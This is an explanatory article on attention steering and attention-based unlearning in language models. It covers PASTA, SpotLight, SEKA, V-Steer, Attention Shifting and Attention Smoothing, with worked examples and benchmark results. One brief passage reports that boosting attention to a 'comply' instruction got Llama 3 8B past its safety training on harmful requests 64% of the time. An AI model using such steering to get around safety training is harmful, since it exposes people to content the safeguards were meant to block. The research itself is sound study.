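Rewording the prompt can bring back the memorised answer just as completely. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' prompts about capitals on 31 models, including recent Qwen and Mistral ones, without adjusting any heads. When the usual question followed the false claim, Qwen3-14B never ranked the memorised capital above the false one. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, it did so in 95% of cases. From the first wording alone, one might have concluded that the model always follows the prompt, or even that it had never learned the capitals.

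Other changes worked in some models and backfired in others. Inserting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b, but lowered it by up to 39 points in one of the Mistral models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between prompt and memory isn't a stable property of a model.

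Without a false claim in the prompt, GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the test books' authors. When these models repeat a false author from the prompt, they may have no stored answer for it to displace. The 5,179 figure matters for the same reason. If GPT-2 doesn't rank "Apple" first even when nothing contradicts it, an answer of "Apple" after amplification may be a second choice that happened to move up.

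When the model does know the fact, the return of "Apple" shows that the false sentence had only kept it out of the output. It doesn't show where "Apple" was stored. The two GPT-2 heads bring "Apple" back by lowering the score of "Google", so the score of "Apple" must come mostly from other parts of the model.

A missing answer is equally poor evidence that the model no longer stores a fact. Someone who saw only Pythia-1.4b's answers with the memory head at −0.7 could have concluded that the model had lost the capitals, although its weights had not changed.

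## Steering attention towards chosen parts of the prompt

To scale a handful of heads, as in the iPhone experiments, researchers first have to find out what those heads do. With attention steering, the user only has to mark the words that should count for more. Steering methods act while the model runs and don't change its parameters. For example, the first sentence of a prompt might open with "Previously" and give Kevin Garnett's profession as basketball player, while the second opens with "Currently" and gives it as baseball player. The prompt then breaks off after "Kevin Garnett is a professional". Garnett really played basketball, so the model's memory and the first sentence both favour "basketball". If the user marks the second sentence, steering should make the model answer "baseball".

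### Multiplying weights and shifting scores

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced an early method called PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by a small number $\alpha$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

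Here $C_i$ is the sum of the weights before rescaling. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100 and then rescaling.

The same change can happen before the softmax. Write $s_j$ for the score of position $j$ and $m_j$ for the number that multiplies its weight. Because softmax exponentiates the scores,

$$\frac{m_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_j + \log m_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + \log m_k}}$$

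So multiplying weights by $m$ and rescaling them gives exactly the same result as adding $\log m$ to the scores.

Two later methods add to the scores directly. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), sets a target for the marked text's share of attention. Whenever a head gives the text less, SpotLight adds $\log(\text{target}/\text{current share})$ to the marked tokens' scores. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant $B$ to those scores in every head, however much attention the marked text already gets. This multiplies the marked tokens' weights by $M = e^B$ before rescaling.

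Suppose a head at the end of the Garnett prompt gives 0.04 of its attention to the marked sentence, 0.16 to the "Previously" sentence and 0.80 to everything else. For simplicity, treat each of the three as one token. Multiplying the first weight by 5 gives 0.20, 0.16 and 0.80, which add up to 1.16. Dividing each by 1.16 gives 0.172, 0.138 and 0.690.

The same calculation works with scores. Scores of −3.22, −1.83 and −0.22 produce the original weights. Adding $\log 5$, about 1.61, to the first score raises it to −1.61. Exponentiating the three scores then gives 0.20, 0.16 and 0.80 again, so the final weights match those from the earlier calculation. The table shows the result of each method for this invented head.

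| Method | Marked weight multiplied by | Marked sentence | "Previously" sentence | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.094 | 0.151 | 0.755 |
| InstABoost, $M = 5$ | 5 | 0.172 | 0.138 | 0.690 |
| PASTA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 100 | 0.806 | 0.032 | 0.161 |

SpotLight falls slightly short of its target because rescaling the weights reduces the increase. With a target of 0.1, the marked text ends up with between 0.091 and 0.1 of the attention in any head that SpotLight adjusts. The weights in every row still add up to 1, so a steered head's output remains a weighted average of its value vectors, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment that gave "Google" a weight of 2.

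The methods also differ in which heads they steer. When Zhang and colleagues applied PASTA to all heads of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse on a formatting task than without steering. So they steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and kept the heads that ranked high on all the tasks. This left 86 of the model's 1,024 heads for the test with new facts.

Venkateswaran and Contractor found nearly the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B. Steering every head worked best, while steering a single layer, or one head in one layer, often did worse than no steering. How strongly each method steers may explain the difference. A factor of 100 takes most of a head's attention away from everything else, while SpotLight with a target of 0.1 leaves at least 90% of the attention where it was.

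### Editing the keys

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which avoids this problem by changing the marked tokens' key vectors before the head computes any scores.

To find out how to change the keys, they show the model a sentence on its own, with a question it answers, and with an unrelated question. Comparing the keys of the answer's tokens across these prompts gives a set of directions associated with relevance. If $P$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a key lying in those directions, a simplified version of the edit is

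$$k' = k + g\,Pk$$

The number $g$ sets the strength. With $g = 1$, the part of the key in the chosen directions doubles and the rest stays the same. The score at a query $q$ changes by $g\,(q \cdot Pk)/\sqrt{d}$.

This shift depends on the query, so it can be negative, whereas SpotLight and InstABoost always raise the marked tokens' scores. An adaptive version mixes several sets of directions to suit each prompt, and its best setting for new facts in Gemma 3 12B was negative, at $g = -5$. Strengthening the "relevance" directions is evidently not the same as raising attention in every model.

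SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a run of Qwen3-8B that normally took 0.55 seconds, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. SpotLight slowed Llama 3.1 8B by 14 to 33% on four sets of prompts.

### New facts that contradict memory

The PASTA and SEKA studies both used CounterFact to test whether steering makes a model accept a new fact. Each study had 5,000 test cases, with prompts in the form of the Garnett example, and marked the "Currently" sentence. A model passes a case if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The first two rows of the table come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Li and colleagues.

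| Model | No steering | Asterisks around the new fact | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.5% | 57.7% | 99.6% | not tested |
| GPT-J | 42.1% | 44.5% | 98.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0% | 57.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0% | 56.2% | 92.7% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6% | 45.5% | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 57.6% | 78.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3% | 48.7% | 68.3% | 98.9% |

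Steering also changed what models wrote. Given a prompt in which Jean Baptiste Pompallier used to be a bishop and is now a cardinal, Gemma 3 4B completed the next sentence with "bishop", but with SEKA it wrote "cardinal".

The effect carried over to other wordings. Zhang and colleagues compared PASTA with putting three solved examples in the prompt, which raised LLaMA-7B's score to 87.5%. But on paraphrased questions, the model scored 49.8% with the solved examples, 52.0% with neither method and 99.6% with PASTA. When the heads were chosen using only the other tasks, LLaMA-7B still scored 98.8% on this one.

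Whether steering overcame the models' memory is less clear. The prompt states both the old fact and the new one, so a model can answer "basketball" by copying it from the first sentence, even if it has never heard of Garnett. Steering attention toward the second sentence takes attention away from the first. The rise from 39% to 99% in Qwen3-8B therefore combines two effects, and neither study separates them. Prompts about invented people would help separate them, because a model has no memory of such people.

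Memory probably plays some part. Without steering, the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models preferred the new fact less often than the smaller ones, which matches what Yu and colleagues found for false claims about capitals. SEKA also worked best with a much larger $g$ for new facts than for an instruction to replace pronouns (1.56 against 0.16 in Qwen3-4B, and 2.42 against 0.16 in Qwen3-14B). But the two tasks used different heads and directions, so the comparison is rough.

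The pass mark is also lenient, because a model that gave "baseball" a probability of 2% and "basketball" 1% would pass even if its most likely next word was "athlete". Amplifying heads in GPT-2 often produced an answer that was neither of the two being compared. CounterFact includes questions about similar subjects for testing edits like ROME's, but neither study reports how steering affects the answers to them.

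SEKA's learned directions also may not matter much. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random directions but chose heads the same way, the scores were still 95.0% in Qwen3-4B, 96.1% in Qwen3-8B, 86.3% in Qwen3-14B and 95.1% in Gemma 3 4B. Only Gemma 3 12B lost most of its gain, falling to 63.1%. In the other four models, enlarging almost any part of the marked tokens' keys seems to produce most of the effect.

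### Facts that the model overlooks

Steering can also help when a prompt contains the answer and nothing contradicts it. Venkateswaran and Contractor used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with ten paragraphs, only two of which contain the facts needed to answer. They steered attention towards those facts, and the share of answers that were exactly right rose from 54% to 59% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 61% to 63% in Qwen2.5 72B. The dataset's labels had already identified the relevant sentences, so this shows that steering helped the models use facts they didn't have to find themselves.

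Li and colleagues gave the models a less precise hint. Their prompts contained 30 passages, one of which held the answer. Language models tend to miss answers in the middle of such prompts. Marking roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passage made Qwen3 models more accurate on answers in the middle than on answers at the ends. Marking all 30 did little for accuracy in the middle and sometimes lowered it, as one would expect when every passage gets the same boost. PASTA mostly reduced accuracy, whichever passages it marked.

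No such improvement appeared when the answer had to come from memory. Guardieiro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B quiz questions from TriviaQA, told it to give the correct, factual answer, and steered attention toward that instruction. The model answered 52% of questions correctly without the instruction, with it, and with InstABoost. PASTA scored 46% and SpotLight 43%. Each figure has a margin of about 10 points, so the two lower scores may be due to chance. The settings for InstABoost also included $M = 1$, which applies no boost, so tuning could have kept its score from falling. An instruction to be correct contains no answers for a head to copy, and attending to it more did not help the model recall answers from its weights.

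### What the rest of the prompt loses

Any attention the marked text gains comes from the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-J to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format. Steering attention toward the formatting instruction, and so away from the biography, raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%. But it lowered the share that were valid and also named the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%.

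SpotLight can do this as well. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to sound sad and asked it how it defines art. With a target of 0.2, it gave a sad definition. With a target of 0.4, it described its sadness and never mentioned art.

The team analysed the trade-off in a simplified model of a transformer that applies rules from its prompt. If $m$ of the marked instruction's rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step, the strength that a competing rule needs to erase a fact or force in a false one grows by a factor of

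$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and $M = 5$, competing text has to be twice as strong. But the same boost weakens useful context, such as the question, and a large enough $B$ stops the model from using that context.

The new-fact tests show little sign of such damage to the text. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B's fluency score, which measures how varied the wording is, was 5.12 with asterisks and 4.89 with PASTA. The score doesn't measure whether the text was true or relevant.

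Steering can also weaken safety training. Guardieiro and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. An instruction to comply never worked by itself, but it succeeded 64% of the time with InstABoost, which drew out answers the model could already give.

### Changing what the head copies

Attention is only half of what determines a position's influence. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the direct contribution of position $t$ to the score of word $y$, through one head, as

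$$c_t = \alpha_t \,\big(r_y \cdot W_O v_t\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $v_t$ is the value vector and $r_y$ is the direction that raises the score of $y$. If the product in brackets is small, putting all of the head's attention on $t$ adds little to that score. Their method, V-Steer, therefore multiplies the value vectors of the marked text by 3.5 and those of conflicting text by 0.25.

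Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two conflicting sentences, one supporting the right word and the other the wrong word. Full attention to either sentence would add 1 to its word's score, and the rest of the model adds 1.5 to the wrong word's score. If we move all the attention to the right sentence, the right word still loses, 1 to 1.5. V-Steer instead multiplies the right sentence's contribution by 3.5 and the wrong sentence's by 0.25. The right word then scores $0.5 \times 3.5 = 1.75$ and the wrong word scores $1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 1.625$, so the right word wins.

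V-Steer succeeds here because, like the GPT-2 experiment, it multiplies without rescaling, so no other position loses influence in that head. But V-Steer scales the same product as attention steering, the attention weight times the value vector, so multiplying by 3.5 doesn't help if the marked text's value vector contributes nothing to the right word.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on conflicting instructions, not on facts. In a typical case, the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, asks for English and the user asks for French. V-Steer runs the prompt once to find the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the predicted next word than the system's does, then edits the stored value vectors in those heads. In the simplest version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message 6.8% of the time without steering and 83.5% with V-Steer.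 Attention steering, tuned with the same effort, did worse than V-Steer in every setting but still usually worked, with rates of 58 to 79%.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) steered models' attention without access to their internals by typing the answer in capital letters within a lowercase text. Every text model they tested that doesn't reason before answering attended more to the capitalized answer, but accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Capitals also change how a model splits a word into tokens, which changes the word's value vectors, so a fall in accuracy may come from what the heads copied rather than where they attended.

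V-Steer's side effects show how steering can hide knowledge. Zeng and colleagues ran a cruder version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, boosting the whole system message and suppressing the whole user message. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 66.1% to 57.6% when they multiplied the user message's value vectors by 0.25, and to 64.2% when they multiplied them by 0.75. The questions were in the user message, so suppressing it gave the model poorer access to what it was being asked, even though its parameters were identical in all three tests.

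### When the steering stops

Neither study of new facts tested what happens after the steering stops, or when the new fact is no longer in the prompt. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so in a fresh run without it, Qwen3-8B would again prefer the new fact in only 39% of cases. Without the new fact in the prompt, steering has no target, and the model would answer a question about Garnett as it did before. ROME's edited model, by contrast, placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome even when the prompt didn't include that claim, because the edit had changed its weights.

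The effect of switching steering off is harder to predict in the middle of a conversation. Once a steered model has written that Garnett plays baseball, that sentence becomes part of the input for its next answer. Software also usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, and those vectors can carry the effects of steering after it is switched off. V-Steer relies on this by editing the stored values once and using them for the rest of the response.

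Venkateswaran and Contractor tested five-turn conversations, in which accuracy in following instructions fell by 9.3% with SpotLight and 18.2% without it. However, they kept SpotLight's steering on throughout. Switching it off after the first turn would show how long a new fact can last in a conversation without any change to the weights.

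## Training a model to forget by changing its attention

Attention steering works only while it is switched on, but training can build a change in attention into the model. Two recent methods do this to make a model forget. Attention Shifting trains the model to attend less to the words that carry a fact. Attention Smoothing trains it to answer as it would if its attention were spread too evenly to recall the fact.

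Researchers call training a model to forget "unlearning". Someone may want a model to stop giving out their personal details, or a publisher may want it to stop reciting a book. A developer could comply by training a new model without the material, but that costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead train the existing model further, using a forget set, which contains the information to remove, and usually a retain set of text that the model should still know. Ideally, the result behaves like a model that was never trained on the forget set.

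### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Facts about a real person can appear anywhere in a model's training data, so it is hard to know how the model would behave without them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 200 authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, and the team fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces in order. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98.

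An unlearning method then has to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, in tasks named forget01, forget05 and forget10 after the percentage forgotten. Because the authors exist nowhere else, a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors shows how a model that never learned about the forgotten ones behaves. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 31 works that use TOFU, compared with 17 for the next most popular benchmark.

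To compare the unlearned model with the fresh copy, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for every question in the forget set:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five false answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded right answer}}$$

They adjust the probabilities for the length of each answer. A low ratio means the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer, even if it no longer produces that answer. A statistical test then compares the two models' ratios across all the questions, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means the test found a clear difference between the models. A high value means it found no clear difference, although with few questions it could miss one. The four simple methods they tried either failed this test or badly damaged the model.

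*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. To measure verbatim recall, the benchmark gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. It also tests whether the model can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could tell from the model's probabilities that it had trained on the text. Other tests measure what the model still knows about the retain set, and how well a method handles large or repeated requests to forget. Most of the eight methods tested reduced recall, but all but one severely leaked what the model had trained on.

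### Attention Shifting

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, first decide which words in the forget set carry the facts. In tidy text such as TOFU's, they use part-of-speech tags. Names, other nouns and verbs count as important, while function words do not. Web text full of code and addresses is harder to tag, so there they mask each token $t$ and measure how much less certain the model's prediction becomes:

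$$I(t) = H(\text{prediction without } t) - H(\text{prediction with } t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give the most useful tokens the lowest scores. By default, the method treats about 60% of the tokens in each text as important.

The next step takes the original model's attention weights and computes a target in which the important tokens get much less attention:

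$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,(1 - \lambda m_j)}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,(1 - \lambda m_k)}$$

The marker $m_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is important and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the important tokens' weights are reduced. Tan and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.99$, which multiplies those weights by 0.01 before rescaling. PASTA does the same to every token outside the marked text. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "Jaime Vasquez", one of TOFU's invented authors, and 0.3 on function words. The name's target weight is then $0.007 / (0.007 + 0.3)$, or about 0.02, and the function words' is about 0.98.

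PASTA would impose these weights while the model runs, but Attention Shifting trains the model to produce them itself. The training loss is

$$L = \alpha \sum \text{KL}\big(A \,\|\, \hat{A}\big) + (1-\alpha) \sum \text{KL}\big(A^{+} \,\|\, A\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first sum covers every head in every layer on the forget set. The second does the same on retained text, where the target $A^{+}$ gives important tokens slightly more attention than before. The number $\alpha$ balances the two sums. The model becomes less likely to give the right answers only because its attention changes, since the loss doesn't penalise those answers directly.

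The team trains only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and freezes the 6.8 billion original parameters of Llama 2 7B. The adapters have about 12 million parameters according to the paper's introduction and 16.8 million according to its appendix, which is about 0.2% of the model's size either way. The adapters modify the queries and keys, because changing the full table of attention weights directly would take too much memory.

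### "Nobody knows"

The main TOFU test removed five invented authors, or 100 questions. The table compares Attention Shifting with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the right answers less likely, used alone and combined with ordinary training on retained text. It also includes ULD, which trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts the assistant's scores from the main model's. Before unlearning, accuracy was 0.70 on the other invented authors and 0.83 on real authors and facts.

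| Method | ROUGE-L on forgotten facts | Forget quality | Accuracy on other invented authors | Accuracy on real authors and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ULD | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Attention Shifting | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Attention Shifting removed the answers about as thoroughly as gradient ascent and did much less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. The comparison is a little unfair to ULD, because the team left out the reworded training data that ULD normally uses. In a separate experiment with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and real biomedical questions, Attention Shifting cut ROUGE-L on the forgotten answers by 93 to 98% and hardly affected the other answers.

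Attention Shifting's forget quality of 0.17 is much lower than ULD's 0.89, but above the threshold of 0.05. Tan and colleagues argue that a retrained model is the wrong standard, because it would invent an answer where a refusal would be safer. They asked each model where the fictional author Evelyn Desmet was born. The original model answered Brussels, ULD's model answered London, and the model trained with Attention Shifting answered "Nobody knows." GPT-4, acting as the judge, found that the Attention Shifting model's answers contained no invented facts and none that it was meant to forget.

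A model that had never heard of Desmet wouldn't respond by refusing, though refusing may well be better than inventing an answer. Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE-L before it learned anything about TOFU's authors, because even a wrong answer shares some wording with the right one. A score of 0.16 is well below that. The refusals may also be partly accidental. The loss contains no examples of refusals, and when asked which themes another author explores, the model answered only "nobody." That word also appears repeatedly in the garbled answers that gradient ascent and other methods produced.

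Weaker settings made the model invent more information. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the target in the Vasquez example would reduce the name's weight only from 0.7 to 0.65. Training toward targets this mild still cut ROUGE-L on the forgotten facts by 69%, but 62% of the answers contained invented information. Tan and colleagues suggest that small attention changes in lower layers grow as they pass through the model.

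### What the adapters leave in place

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method "focuses on behavioural suppression rather than complete representational erasure". They expect that traces of the facts may remain in the model, and that fine-tuning on the forgotten data can bring the answers back.

Because training changes only the adapters, removing them restores the original model exactly, including every fact it stored. A developer could merge the adapters into the query and key matrices before releasing the model, so that nobody could simply remove them, but the value, output and MLP matrices would still be unchanged. If an MLP layer stores Desmet's birthplace, as causal tracing suggests for many facts, training has not changed it. The same is true if the fact is stored in a head's value and output matrices, like the mapping from "iPod" to "Apple" in GPT-2 XL.

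Attention Shifting trains adapters on only the queries and keys, so training can affect the answers only by changing where heads attend, much as an attention knockout does. It therefore removes access to the facts, and we can conclude this without testing the finished model.

The adapters must also contain some information about what to suppress, since the model has to attend normally to the authors it should remember. In one example, the model could no longer say when Jaime Vasquez was born but still answered a question about the writing workshops Vasquez had attended, so it wasn't simply ignoring the name.

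### How temperature flattens attention

Attention Smoothing, from Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, doesn't choose which words should lose attention. It flattens every head's attention pattern by dividing the scores by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged. Dividing the attention scores by $\tau$ raises the ratio between any two attention weights to the power $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 2.3$, a weight that was 100 times as large as another becomes only about 7 times as large. (The temperature setting in many chatbots applies instead to the scores of possible next words.)

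An invented head at the end of "Paris is the capital of" attends only to "Paris", "capital" and "is", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. At $\tau = 1$, exponentiating the scores gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so "Paris" gets a weight of 0.84. At $\tau = 2.3$, the scores become 1.30, 0.43 and 0, which exponentiate to 3.69, 1.54 and 1, and the weight on "Paris" falls to 0.59. The last column of the table uses the assumptions from the first example of this kind, that full attention to "Paris" adds 5 to the score of "France" and full attention to "capital" subtracts 1. Attention to "is" adds nothing.

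| Temperature | "Paris" | "capital" | "is" | Added to the score of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| 2.3 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| Infinite | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.3 |

The effect is larger in longer texts, where more tokens compete for attention. With 100 tokens, an infinite temperature would leave "Paris" with a weight of 0.01. Zare Zade and colleagues prove that the entropy of a head's attention pattern rises with temperature at the rate

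$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\tau^3}$$

where the variance of the scores is weighted by the attention they currently receive. The variance is zero only if all the scores are equal, so a higher temperature always flattens a pattern that isn't already flat.

To test whether flattening attention ruins grammar along with facts, the team had GPT-4o mark which words in TOFU's answers state a fact and which only hold the sentence together, then ran the model on those answers at different temperatures. The correct words became less probable in both groups, but the drop was much larger for the factual words. Above a temperature of about 4, the model almost always produced gibberish.

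They also prove that some temperature removes the facts and keeps the text fluent. But the proof assumes that factual words need sharply focused attention and that function words don't. It also assumes that the lowest temperature that removes the facts is below the highest one that keeps the text fluent. This is close to what they set out to prove, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Learning from a model with flattened attention

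Running a model at a high temperature would make it worse at everything, so the flattened model serves only as a teacher. It is a frozen copy of the original, with the temperature raised in every head. A second copy, the student, keeps its normal temperature and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on the forget set. The loss is

$$L = \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big) + L_{\text{retain}}$$

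Here $p$ is the probability each model gives to every possible next token, averaged over the positions in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on forgetting. The retain loss either continues ordinary training on the retain set or keeps the student's outputs on that set close to the original model's.

The teacher has the same parameters as the original model, so it stores the same facts but has worse access to them. The student therefore learns to behave like a model that has the facts but can't retrieve them.

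On TOFU, the team used a temperature of 2.3 and scored models in two ways, both from 0 to 100. Forget efficacy combines five measures, including how little of the right answer the model produces, how low a probability it assigns to that answer and how varied its wording is. Model utility combines similar measures on material the model should retain. On forget10, the original model had a forget efficacy of 3.19 and a utility of 75.85. Attention Smoothing raised forget efficacy to 78.72 and lowered utility to 73.82. The rival method with the best average of the two scores trains the model to answer "I don't know". It scored 61.27 for forget efficacy and 74.24 for utility.

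TOFU's forget quality compares the model with one that never learned the facts, which forget efficacy doesn't do. Attention Smoothing does well on a rough version of such a comparison, since its ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors was 0.35, almost the same as the 0.36 of a Llama 2 model that had never seen TOFU. Its answers also resemble guesses. Asked to name the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, the original model would have said Nikolai Abilov, while the student confidently named "Yevgeny Grinch". Tan and colleagues would count that as a failure, since they want the model to refuse. When Zare Zade and colleagues added training on refusals, forget efficacy rose to 86.94 and utility to 75.60.

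Flattening only a few layers worked nearly as well. When the teacher's temperature was raised only in layers 6 to 8, forget efficacy on forget10 was 77.14 and utility was 71.64. Flattening a single layer made factual words much less probable mainly when it was one of layers 3 to 8. The team sees this as consistent with earlier evidence that facts are stored in early layers. But early heads also help to assemble a name from its tokens, so flattening them may only keep the model from putting together "Nikolai Abilov", as blocking early attention may have done with names in the Qwen models. The result shows that recall needs focused attention in these layers, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored there.

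### News articles that the model half forgets

Attention Smoothing did less well on MUSE's news articles. The table shows the version that keeps outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. The first three columns give ROUGE scores out of 100. "Retrained" is a model trained on the retained articles but not the forgotten ones.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles | Privacy leakage |
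|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Attention Smoothing | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 59.6 |

Given the start of a forgotten article, the model reproduced less of the rest than a retrained model that had never read the article, so it had forgotten too much of the wording. But it still remembered too much of the content. It scored 46.8 on questions about the forgotten articles, which is only a little more than halfway from the original model's 64.4 to the retrained model's 32.8.

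We might expect this if training had mainly blocked one way of reaching the information. The forget set consists of articles, so continuing an article is close to what the student practised, while a question refers to the same facts in different words. The pattern didn't hold for the Harry Potter books, where the student scored 28.6 on questions about the content, slightly below the retrained model's 30.3, and 5.3 on verbatim recall, compared with the retrained model's 14.4.

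The privacy score shows the overshoot in another way. Lee and colleagues define it as

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The AUC measures how well the model's probabilities separate forgotten articles from ones that no version of the model has seen. A retrained model should be unable to separate them, which gives an AUC of about 0.5. A PrivLeak of 59.6% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.8, which means that the model's probabilities would make a randomly chosen forgotten article look less familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one about 80% of the time. An outsider could use this difference to work out which articles the developer had removed.

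### Which weights the training changes

Unlike Attention Shifting, Attention Smoothing can alter a model's MLP layers. Zare Zade and colleagues minimise their loss over all the language model's parameters and describe no adapters for these experiments, so training can change the MLP matrices as well as the query, key, value and output matrices.

The loss also compares only the outputs of the teacher and the student, so the student's attention doesn't have to become flatter. The student could learn to spread its attention when it reads about Abilov, weaken the association in an MLP layer, or keep the association and cancel its effect in a later layer. All three could produce the same answers. Attention Smoothing may therefore change stored knowledge as well as access to it, and its scores don't show how much of each it changed.

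In one experiment, the team used the method to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, which the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP measures. In this case, the student imitated the teacher's internal vectors at layer 7, and training updated only the MLP weights of layers 5, 6 and 7. In Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 32.1% on the biology questions and from 44.8% to 31.7% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%.

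The target came entirely from a change in attention, but training reached it by changing only MLP weights. Success with an attention-based target therefore doesn't show that attention held the facts. This result doesn't show that the MLP layers held them either, just as a successful ROME edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored.

Tan and colleagues found something similar when they moved their adapters. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell by 98.8% with adapters on the queries and keys, and by 97.9% with adapters only on the values. A value adapter changes what a head copies, which in turn changes where later heads attend.

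*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) goes further, leaving attention patterns almost unchanged in models that process both images and text. It puts adapters only on the value matrices and trains them to push the value vectors toward zero on the forget set. The loss also penalises the right answers and keeps the value vectors for retained questions close to their original values. The aim is for the model to forget some details about a person, such as occupation and date of birth, while remembering others, such as hobbies.

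In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten details of people in photos fell from 69.7% to 20.1%, while accuracy on retained details fell from 43.8% to 39.2%. Both parts of the forgetting loss mattered, since accuracy on the forgotten details was still 57.4% without the push toward zero and 64.4% without the penalty on right answers. The model's attention patterns changed only slightly, so forgetting doesn't require a model to stop attending to anything. Goh and colleagues treat the value vectors as a useful place to intervene, but don't assume the facts are stored only there.

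The forgetting also depended on the photos and the wording of the questions. When they changed both, LLaVA's accuracy on the details it had been trained to forget fell only from 50.2% before unlearning to 44.4% after. In Qwen2-VL, a model of similar size, it fell further, from 45.6% to 28.0%. The adapters had mostly kept LLaVA from recalling the facts in response to particular photos and wordings, and a different photo or wording could still bring out many of them.

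## Testing whether forgotten facts are still in the model

When a model can't name an author after unlearning, researchers can try to recover the name without supplying it. If they succeed more often than chance, the weights still hold the fact, but a failure doesn't show that training erased it.

### Rewording the question

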